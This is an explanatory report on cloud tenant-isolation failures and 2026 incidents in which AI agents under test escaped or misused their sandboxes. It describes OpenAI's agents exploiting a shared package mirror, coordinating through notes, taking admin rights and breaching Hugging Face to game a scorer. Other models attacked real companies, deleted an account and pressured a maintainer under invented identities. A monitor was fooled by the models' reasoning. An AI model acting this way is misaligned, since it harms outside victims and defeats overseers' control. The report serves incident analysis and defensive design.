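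*Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) extends this kind of attack to files. Sandboxes started from the same container image may share one copy of its files in the host's memory, even under gVisor, which does not necessarily make private copies. One sandbox can then time how quickly a file loads to learn something about another's pattern of use, but not the contents of its private files. Reinforcement learning systems start thousands of sandboxes from the same image, so this sharing is likely to be common in laboratories.

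Nobody has reported real attacks using any of these three methods. The lack of reports is less reassuring here than it is for a database, because reading leftover memory or timing a file leaves few traces in logs.

### Research clusters left open

The largest known series of attacks went through Ray, a framework for spreading work across machines, which had an interface that ran any job it received without requiring a password. The attackers therefore did not need to break through the isolation between tenants. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, considered the missing password a design choice because its instructions told users to run Ray only inside a trusted network, but many users exposed it to the internet anyway.

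In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over such clusters since at least September 2023, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The attackers had used the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency and had access to models, datasets and credentials for other services. Anyscale disputed that the missing password was a vulnerability, so some security scanners did not warn about it.

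In November 2025, Oligo described a new campaign in which attackers used captured clusters to find and attack others. It counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, though attackers had not necessarily taken over all of them, and not all of them necessarily belonged to research teams. The attackers did not need to be customers of the same cloud or find a flaw in its software, because the research environment had no boundary against outsiders.

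### Why the counts give no rate

People usually count software flaws using the CVE catalogue, which gives each publicly known flaw a number, but many cloud flaws never enter it. Wiz's *The Open Cloud Vulnerability & Security Issue Database*, a public list that anyone can add to, was created because providers rarely issue CVE numbers for mistakes in their own services. The industry also has no agreed way to grade or track such mistakes. ExtraReplica received no CVE number, and neither did CosmosEscape, according to Expert Insights' *Cosmos DB Flaw Put Every Database On The Service At Risk*.

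This practice varies. In September 2026, a different Cosmos DB flaw received a CVE number, as STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-69857* (2026) records. If providers start to number more flaws, the count will rise even if isolation has not worsened.

Existing catalogues give very different totals. GCVE's list has 131 entries under improper isolation, a category that covers any product that fails to keep privilege levels apart. A Vulners search for "cross tenant" in June 2026 returned 540 matches. Text searches can find the same flaw more than once. The ChromaDB flaw, for example, has separate entries for the Python and Rust versions.

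Even a complete count of failures would not give a failure rate without a denominator, such as the number of tenants, the time they spent on shared systems or the number of attacks they faced. Providers don't publish these figures. Microsoft did not say how many customers CosmosEscape could have affected, according to Claims Journal's *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026). Unit 42 had to start several thousand containers to estimate that about 37% of new containers ran on the kind of cluster it had broken into.

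Academic figures have related problems. *From Hypervisor to Container* (Baviskar, R and Nath, 2026) reviews 118 papers on cloud isolation. One of those papers analysed 185 vulnerability reports and concluded that 86.5% of attacks on rented cloud infrastructure start inside a virtual machine. The percentage describes where reported flaws could be exploited, so a customer can't use it to estimate how likely an attack is.

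The cases also depend on who looked for flaws and where they looked. Bounties attract researchers to the companies that pay them, and a flaw that affects thousands of customers brings more publicity than one that affects ten. Wiz found ChaosDB, ExtraReplica, CosmosEscape and the flaws in all three AI platforms. Azure may account for most of the cases partly because of Wiz's interests, so its share is poor evidence that it is less secure than its competitors.

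Palo Alto Networks and Wiz both sell cloud security, so they have a reason to stress the danger. The affected companies confirmed the flaws, but claims about what an attacker could have done next are less certain, because researchers usually stop before testing them on real customers.

A low count of known flaws can equally mean that nobody has looked for them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov left libkrun out of their ranking because they found no published flaws in it, but also no academic study and no continuous automated testing by its developers. AI is making it easier to look for flaws. An early version of Wiz's own AI tool for finding vulnerabilities helped to find CosmosEscape, so the number of known flaws may grow quickly for a while as such tools examine old software.

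Other failures stay private because the provider finds and fixes them itself. Failures that outsiders report can take a long time to become public. Microsoft and Wiz disclosed CosmosEscape eight months after it was reported, so a survey of cloud flaws at the start of 2026 would have missed the most serious one in the record.

A lack of known attacks may also reflect incomplete records. A provider can rule out exploitation only for the period its logs cover and the actions they record. For example, Microsoft lacked the relevant logs in the Storm-0558 case.

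Surveys of actual breaches avoid some of these biases but do not measure how often isolation between tenants fails. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches attributed about 22% to abused credentials and 20% to exploited software flaws. These figures describe how intruders first entered an organisation, and they do not separate attacks between tenants from other attacks. They also leave out breaches that Verizon classed as staff error or misuse. A wrong cloud setting would usually count as an error, so the figures cannot be used to determine whether misconfiguration or faulty software causes more harm.

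### Which failure is most common

In the cloud and AI-platform cases, the most common failure is too much access behind the first boundary. A software flaw or an ordinary product feature let the researchers run code, and they then reached other customers through a broad credential, an open internal network or a shared service. ChaosDB, Azurescape and CosmosEscape all depended on secrets that gave far more access than the task required. ExtraReplica depended on a network that let one customer's server contact another's.

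This conclusion is fairly certain for the published cases but much less certain for isolation failures in general. Researchers who get into a provider's internal systems look for powerful credentials, and a finding without any would seem less newsworthy. Attacks through shared hardware are harder to detect and probably underrepresented. Most of the thousands of flaws in the Linux kernel do not let anyone reach another tenant, so a count of flaws alone would overstate the role of faulty software.

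Wiz used the lessons of its research to develop PEACH, a method for reviewing how well a service isolates its tenants. Wiz says in *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications* that it uses the method in its own design reviews. A reviewer first lists the interfaces that customers can use and the boundaries behind them, then grades each boundary on five points whose initials spell PEACH.

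| Point | What a strong boundary has |
|---|---|
| Privilege | Tenants and the machines they run on have minimal permissions |
| Encryption | A separate key encrypts each tenant's data |
| Authentication | Each tenant uses its own key to communicate with the control plane |
| Connectivity | Machines cannot contact each other unless the tenants involved approve |
| Hygiene | No unnecessary secrets, software or logs lie around |

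Azurescape was a failure of privilege, because a credential for one small task could control a cluster. ExtraReplica was a failure of connectivity, and ChaosDB was a failure of both connectivity and hygiene. In CosmosEscape, each account had its own access key, but a shared service could fetch all of them, so a reviewer has to check more than whether a rule is formally met.

If a boundary scores badly, Wiz suggests that the provider reduce what users can do through the interface, strengthen or replace the boundary, or give each tenant or region its own copy of a shared component. With a separate master key for each region, CosmosEscape would still have been serious, but an attacker in one region could not have opened databases in the others.

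A laboratory can apply PEACH to its own systems by treating each evaluation run as a tenant and the agent's tools as the customer interface. Simplifying that interface is the hardest improvement to make, because an agent restricted to a few simple commands cannot do much of the work being tested. Giving each run its own copies of shared services is easier but requires more machines.

PEACH gives no probability of failure. Wiz derived it from cases where isolation had failed, and PEACH includes no comparison showing that services with good grades fail less often. It is most useful as a checklist of known mistakes.

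### When layers fail together

Providers and laboratories layer isolation boundaries so that a single flaw exposes little. The benefit depends heavily on whether the boundaries fail for different reasons. The following figures are invented because no measured ones exist.

Suppose two layers each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail that year is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

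Now suppose that half of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, such as one stolen administrator credential. The shared cause has a 0.5% chance of occurring. Each layer also has about a 0.5% chance of failing separately, so the chance that both do is about 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025. The total chance that both layers fail is about 0.005025, or roughly 1 in 200. The pair fails about 50 times as often as before, even though each layer is just as reliable.

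By the same arithmetic, paying for a third layer with the same weakness leaves the total failure rate at about 1 in 200, because the stolen credential disables that layer too. A third layer with the same 1% failure rate but no shared cause reduces the total to about 1 in 20,000.

Azure's two database services illustrate the difference. Under ExtraReplica, private network access protected the customers who had chosen it, because it did not depend on the identity check that had failed. It gave no protection under CosmosEscape, because the query service that the researchers took over also enforced the network rules.

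It is harder to make isolation boundaries fail independently when someone is attacking them than when failures are accidental. Two machines may break down for unrelated reasons, but an intruder who gets through one boundary can use any credentials and information gained there to attack the next. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one breach is also close to certain in an evaluation with thousands of sandboxes.

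A laboratory can look for shared causes of failure by listing the credentials, administrators and software that could disable each layer of isolation, then checking whether any of them could disable more than one. For example, one credential left in a virtual machine may defeat both the virtual machine and the separate cloud account it runs in.

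## How did OpenAI's test agents get out in July 2026?

The agents, whose hacking ability OpenAI was testing, got out through the internal package mirror, which OpenAI had deliberately left open to their sandboxes. Within days they had broken into Hugging Face, and by 19 July they had administrator rights over a cluster in OpenAI's own research environment. Agents had already used the mirror to reach the internet in May, and staff had noticed part of the problem three times before the break-in. The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026.

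### The intended design

Each run had its own container, and the limits on its network access depended on the task. Some runs had no internet access or tools by design, while others could install packages from the mirror or browse through the web cache.

The mirror ran Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI hosted itself. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident on 21 July, it called the setup "a highly isolated environment". That description fit the containers' direct connections, but Artifactory itself could reach the internet, and many workloads shared one Artifactory credential.

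Artifactory also does not keep different users' activity apart, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The mirror therefore connected every container that used it to the internet and to the other containers. The paper is an outside review of the incident for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

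### May: the first way out

An agent wrote a file to the mirror as early as 20 April. On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a task it could not complete. The agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried to make the mirror fetch the files and failed. On 12 May, an agent in another run needed a missing protein database file and left a note on the mirror asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own.

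The research workloads were no longer isolated from one another. The agents could exchange these notes without exploiting a flaw, because their shared credential let them leave files on the mirror as well as fetch packages. In addition to using containers, OpenAI should have given each run a separate credential that was valid only for fetching packages.

On 26 May, agents got around the block on direct internet connections by getting the mirror to send requests for them. This transitive access broke the boundary between research and the internet. The mirror should also have had an allowlist limiting its own traffic to the package registries.

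The same day, other agents reached the internet through the web cache. They found six Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and used them to create a repository there. The cache's central controls did not stop them. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode was connected to the July break-in.

At about this time, an internal team saw an agent exchanging notes and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response. The leaders who handled the next security incident, in July, did not know that the agents had been exchanging notes or understand why it mattered.

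### June: an alert, an outage and a partial repair

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. On 26 June, agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory that let them use the shared credential to gain administrator access. They created administrator accounts on the mirror that would outlast their runs, and by 29 June they could run commands on it.

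The boundary between the mirror's users and its administrators failed. A separate mirror for cybersecurity tests would have kept the damage away from other research, and an alert for new administrator accounts could have exposed the takeover the same day.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool did raise an alarm, reporting that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the mirror to exchange notes and reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons, though scanning may look normal in a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had no rule requiring staff to stop a run when its agents use a shared service to get past their limits.

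The agents kept control of the mirror for another week, until their traffic overloaded it late on 4 July. The next day, responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator-level control. They took the mirror offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July they brought a rebuilt mirror online, and the rebuild wiped the notes. They stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests that agents could make. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog the same day.

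These repairs closed one way of becoming an administrator, but test containers could still contact the mirror, and the mirror could still contact the internet. Artifactory also had other flaws. Willison (2026) noted that a later version's release notes listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

### 8 to 13 July: the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI then launched ExploitGym on a much larger scale, with at least tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. In the main set of transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied, the first runs started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Just over three hours later, an agent reached a public bug-tracking page through the mirror. The boundary with the internet had failed in the same place as in May, and the mirror still had no effective limits on its own traffic.

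On 9 July, two agents separately gained root access to the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls, the second layer of containment, blocked it. The agent then went through the mirror, which those controls allowed it to contact.

Agents also replaced a trusted container image in the mirror's store with one of their own. Any later test that fetched the image would have run the agents' code, but OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. This was another failure of the boundary between workloads. The usual backup defense is for each machine to check an image's digital signature before running it.

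Once online, the agents used other people's systems as stepping stones. One was an application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open without a login. The agents took over the customer's container, but Modal said its platform and isolation were not compromised. OpenAI said in a July update that, as part of the incident, the agents had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services.

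On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, all of which allowed changes to the site. The next day, agents uploaded malicious data that made one of Hugging Face's production workers reveal its credentials. By that afternoon they could run commands there. The boundary between customers' files and the servers that process them had failed. Sandboxing the workers and withholding powerful credentials from them should have limited the damage, but these workers' credentials gave access to much more of Hugging Face's systems.

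The agents eventually ran code on 41 production workers. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent changed a private repository and submitted the change for approval, but the proposal was closed and the change did not reach any product.

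Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out on 13 July, without knowing whose they were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site or with the software it distributes. Most of the intrusion happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day.

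The attack had already slowed by then, possibly for reasons unrelated to defence. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important ones in the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them, but could not identify it.

OpenAI did not know about any of this while it was happening. Forlini (2026) gives this as a main finding in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* and judges the company's monitoring inadequate. Monitoring the mirror's outgoing traffic should have provided a backup when the internet boundary failed, since a package mirror has little reason to exchange data with Hugging Face's production servers for days.

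### 13 to 21 July: inside OpenAI's own cluster

On 13 July, agents regained administrator rights over the mirror by stealing the secret key it used to sign credentials. They left material from this theft in a part of the mirror that anyone on the network could read without logging in. Six days later, agents in a separate run, powered by a different unreleased model, found the material and used it to become administrators. Clearing the mirror's storage between runs, or giving each evaluation its own mirror, would have prevented one run from using what another had stolen.

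Agents also escaped from a container to its host machine through an already public Linux flaw, then became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster. The container's isolation should have been backed up by quickly patching the flaw or by running the container inside a virtual machine. OpenAI gives the times of the main events on 19 July.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity by accounts associated with the mirror |
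| 14:43 | Agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud store |
| 15:59 | Agents gain root access to the machine under the mirror |
| 16:35 | Agents use the cluster's credentials to create a pod with privileged access |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

The agents read the secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, and nearly three more hours passed before anyone began stopping the runs. Monitoring had worked again, but the response was too slow for agents that could take over a new system within an hour or two. Automatically suspending the run would have been a better backup than an alert that required a person to act.

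The agents also set up public entry points that may have let internet traffic reach part of OpenAI's internal test infrastructure. They could change the network boundary because they had reached the control plane. Credentials found inside a test environment should never have allowed them to do that.

OpenAI did not connect this activity with Hugging Face until the next day, 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the address of OpenAI's mirror in their own evidence. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. It disclosed its role on 21 July.

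OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work with the family of models behind the incident, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

### Why the agents pushed at the boundary

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. OpenAI later concluded that the models had resorted to unacceptable strategies because their tasks were hard. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, accounted for about 5% of the agents.

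Part of the explanation is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a route the developers did not intend. OpenAI found in its training records that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings over one of the training runs that produced the research model. Some of these attempts succeeded and earned a reward, which encouraged more. An evaluation does not adjust the model's weights, so the agents in July had presumably learned this behavior in training.

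The leaks in May and June probably made this worse. The research model was in training while the mirror had an unintended route to the internet, and OpenAI lists using that route among the habits the model developed. A weak boundary around training can therefore do lasting damage, because rebuilding the mirror does not remove what the model learned from using it.

OpenAI also let some of the agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to measure the upper limit of their ability. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe the sandbox and find the notes on the mirror.

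Many of the agents' tasks may have had no solution. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the mirror. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. OpenAI reports that both difficulty and time increased the risk of misbehaviour, and agents spend longer on hard tasks, so these figures do not prove that impossibility itself was the cause.

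A task that was never solved may still be solvable. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI's models failed to solve a smaller share than that, perhaps because OpenAI's scoring accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it.

In its first disclosure, OpenAI said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would reject a flag obtained this way. OpenAI was not running that check, so the attack could not have improved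 their scores.

OpenAI told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt, so outsiders cannot tell whether it also told agents to stay inside the sandbox. Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and took part anyway, while others refused. About 700 agents joined the attack, a small minority of those OpenAI had launched. Tests on this scale need a boundary that can stop a minority of agents that keep trying to cross it, even if most never approach it.

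### Which of the three boundaries failed?

The boundary between research workloads failed first and most often. It failed in May, when agents began leaving notes for one another, and again when they took over the mirror, tampered with a shared image and reused a stolen key. The boundary with the internet failed in May and again on 8 July, both times through a service that workloads shared. If each run had had its own mirror, the agents might still have escaped, but they could not have used the mirror to pool their discoveries.

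OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data or the functionality or availability of its products. This does not show that the boundary between research and production would have stopped the agents, because they may never have tried to cross it. Their goal was to pass a test, and customers' conversations would not have helped.

A better test of the boundary is which systems the agents could have accessed with the stolen credentials. They obtained tokens for OpenAI's secrets store, for the service that manages its cloud identities and for a pipeline that automatically builds and tests code. They also tested several kinds of cloud permission. OpenAI does not say what those attempts revealed, how many of the 956 secrets still worked or whether any were valid in production. The secrets included credentials for sensors used by the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm.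 OpenAI does not report that agents used these credentials, but someone who controlled the sensors might be able to weaken the record an investigation depends on.

It is also unclear who else could have obtained the secrets. During an earlier ExploitGym run, the mirror's signing key ended up on an outside site. OpenAI does not say whether any of the 956 secrets also left its network. Its statement about impact covers customers and products, but not model weights or unpublished research.

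OpenAI hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but does not specify which findings they checked. Hugging Face's investigation independently supports the account of what happened on Hugging Face's systems, but cannot confirm what the agents could reach inside OpenAI. Nobody has reported a breach of OpenAI's production systems, but the published evidence does not establish that the boundary around them held. To show that it did, OpenAI would need to publish what each group of stolen credentials gave access to.

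### Would production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI's technical report states that the company's production safeguards "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". None of them was running on these evaluations. The evidence for this detection claim differs from one safeguard to another.

OpenAI found that its production classifiers would have flagged the models' high-risk answers in ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues thought the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not investigate this. Their view is plausible because ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, which is also why OpenAI had switched the classifiers off.

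These classifiers have trouble distinguishing attacks from research into attacks. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It had to run an openly available Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem until OpenAI gave them access without the classifiers.

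OpenAI's products also come with standing instructions that tell the model to stay within bounds. With these instructions and its product software, OpenAI measured a hundredfold drop in the models' tendency to attack infrastructure, but that might not have been enough at this scale. If the same reduction had applied to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, about seven would still have joined. A single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

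A third safeguard, called auto-review, has another model check risky actions before they happen. OpenAI ran it on a selection of transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. The company does not report how often auto-review flags harmless actions, which would matter in a test where nearly every action resembles an attack. In a product, auto-review can prompt the user to confirm a risky action, but in an unattended evaluation it would have to block the action or stop the run.

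The missing safeguard that would have helped most was probably monitoring of the models' chain of thought, the text they write while reasoning. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way. Monitoring would not have lowered the models' scores, because the monitors only read what the models write. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

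This estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitor better at recognising such behaviour. An alert a day before the breach could also have come after the agents reached the internet on 8 July. Alerts also help only if staff act on them. In June, staff received one, correctly identified its source and let the run continue.

The lack of these safeguards helps explain the incident, but the evidence does not show that they would have prevented it. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers that block hacking, but a much weaker one for not monitoring the agents' reasoning. It now requires monitoring for this kind of test.

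### What the outside review covered

METR and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI did not pay METR for the review, but it provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate about the agents' behaviour, including which models took part, what they did and why. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of the evidence dated from 7 July or later.

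The agreed scope excluded several of the most important questions about separation. The reviewers did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had compromised its systems or how well the company responded. They also did not study the earlier incidents in training or the takeover of OpenAI's cluster on 19 July. They therefore could not confirm that customers' data was safe. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication.

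METR had proposed what independent investigators should receive after a serious incident, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The access OpenAI gave METR met only part of that proposal.

| METR's proposal | What the reviewers had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
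| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small amount of activity |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data | No study of how the behaviour arose in training |

The reviewers also could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and supplied a larger set after they pointed out gaps. The reviewers traced a random sample of 100 of the agents' messages back to the transcripts and concluded that the agents in the larger set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

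Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the reviewers relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They made errors that the reviewers did not notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts. The reviewers saw no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out.

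OpenAI was allowed to remove any non-public information from the review. The reviewers say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They stand by their findings, but admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

Despite these limits, the review corrected OpenAI's first explanation of why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. It is good evidence of what the agents did and were trying to do during one week in July. Outsiders still depend mainly on OpenAI's own account of its internal boundaries before and after that week.

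## What happened when test environments were left open?

In most of the other testing incidents of 2026, agents already had a working internet connection, so they did not need to escape. They used the connection to attack companies or deceive people who had nothing to do with the test. Three faults made this possible. Some machines had a wrong network setting. Two organisations that ran tests together both wrongly believed the environment was sealed. Some evaluators allowed internet access on purpose but did little to enforce limits on its use.

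### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar cases. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, after finding signs that Claude might have been online. By the next day, it had identified three incidents, involving six of 141,006 runs. In four of those six, Claude attacked the same organisation.

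All six took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests unreleased models for several large AI developers. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into another machine on the network to retrieve the flag. Anthropic's prompts described the network as a simulation with no internet access, which was false, and set no limits on where the model could look.

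Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. After failing to find the flag on its intended target, it found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In four runs it broke into the company's systems, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it also deleted a user's account. The model recognised in every run that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

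Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting its fictional target to install it. Fifteen real systems installed it in less than an hour, before PyPI's security systems removed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the company's scanner leaked credentials that the model used to enter the company's database. Early on, the model had written that publishing such a package on the real internet would be wrong. It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, and later assumed that the scanners were scripted actors.

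An internal research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model tested whether its internet connection was real and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's systems. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and ended the attack.

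In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which had happened in January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software prevented it from quitting. It tried to give up seven more times. It also got into a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. The model treated the machine as part of the exercise and continued until it had used up its text allowance.

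The research model later found the same route to the internet that the January model had used, so the route had stayed open for months. By 30 July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the first three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In two of the four incidents, the model looked elsewhere because its intended target had gone offline, and on a sealed network those runs would have just failed.

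### Who thought the environment was sealed?

The wrong setting stayed in place partly because neither Anthropic nor Irregular checked it carefully. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies and said neither had known about the open connection. Either could have found it by testing every internet route before the runs began or by reading the network logs more thoroughly.

The two companies may have made opposite assumptions about internet access. *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the laboratories and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, and that these evaluations typically had internet access. Anthropic, however, was telling its models that they had none. Each company could therefore have followed its usual practice and still produced an environment that neither intended.

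The same problem affected Irregular's other customers. Reuters (2026) reported that Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company after an error by Irregular put the model online. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited a source who said it had changed the victim's internal systems. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reported that OpenAI also attributed an incident, separate from the Hugging Face break-in, to a misconfiguration by Irregular.

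In May, during tests run by Irregular, Gemini entered three companies' systems. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) summarises a statement by Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, who said Gemini had used public information and guessed login details to enter three websites it believed were authorised targets. Google said that the model stopped once it determined that the systems were real, and that the companies suffered no damage. The Journal reported that Gemini guessed passwords in one run and found exposed credentials in public repositories in the other two.

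Irregular told Sabin that the relevant laboratories had known since late July, which suggests that Google waited about seven weeks to confirm the incidents publicly. Google said it had made sure the three companies were aware, but did not say when.

Irregular, the evaluator, describes the exercise in *Addressing Recent Incidents* as a simulation of a malicious employee trying to steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular usually checks that a fictional company name is unused, but the check missed a little-known real domain. The model's instructions named the target and gave its internal addresses, and most runs stayed inside the simulation. In a handful, models attacked the real domain, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular said this had happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Its tests usually have to be finished within 48 to 72 hours, which can't leave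 much time to check the setup.

Irregular maintains that all the public disclosures concern one underlying issue from a single evaluation scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Only the Opus 4.7 case depended on the shared company name. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident", according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He also noted that an outside reader could not check anything in Irregular's report.

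Irregular has not published a total number of incidents or victims. The laboratories' figures can't be added together to get one, because models from different laboratories attacked the same domain. Opus 4.7 found user accounts in the real company's system, and Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left them there.

Irregular also argues that these tests are hard to monitor, because ordinary monitoring tools flag the hacking that the exercise requires. Justin Elze, a security executive at TrustedSec, replied that solving this was essentially Irregular's job, according to The Record. The open connection should have been easier to detect than the models' misconduct, because any traffic between a supposedly sealed machine and the internet is a sign of a fault, whatever the model is doing.

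### Searching the old transcripts

For its July review, Anthropic used AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts, which included the January incident, in August while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR.

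Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including reinforcement learning runs, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and the logs of agents started by other agents. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

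This makes a large number of undiscovered break-ins at Anthropic unlikely, but the result depends on Claude's judgement. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, also built on a Claude model, on three of the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic showed it the messages, commands and results without the reasoning, it flagged about half. If the reviewer in the large scan read the same kind of reasoning, it might have accepted similar excuses, although it did catch the Mythos 5 incident.

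The scan also covered only Anthropic's transcripts. Google, Meta and OpenAI may have run their own searches, but their statements on the Irregular cases include no comparable figures.

### Internet access given on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes what some of the agents did with the connection.

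AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so about nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or roughly one in five, went out of scope.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a real maintainer of the project to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent files and messages to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

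AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system to monitor the evaluation itself.

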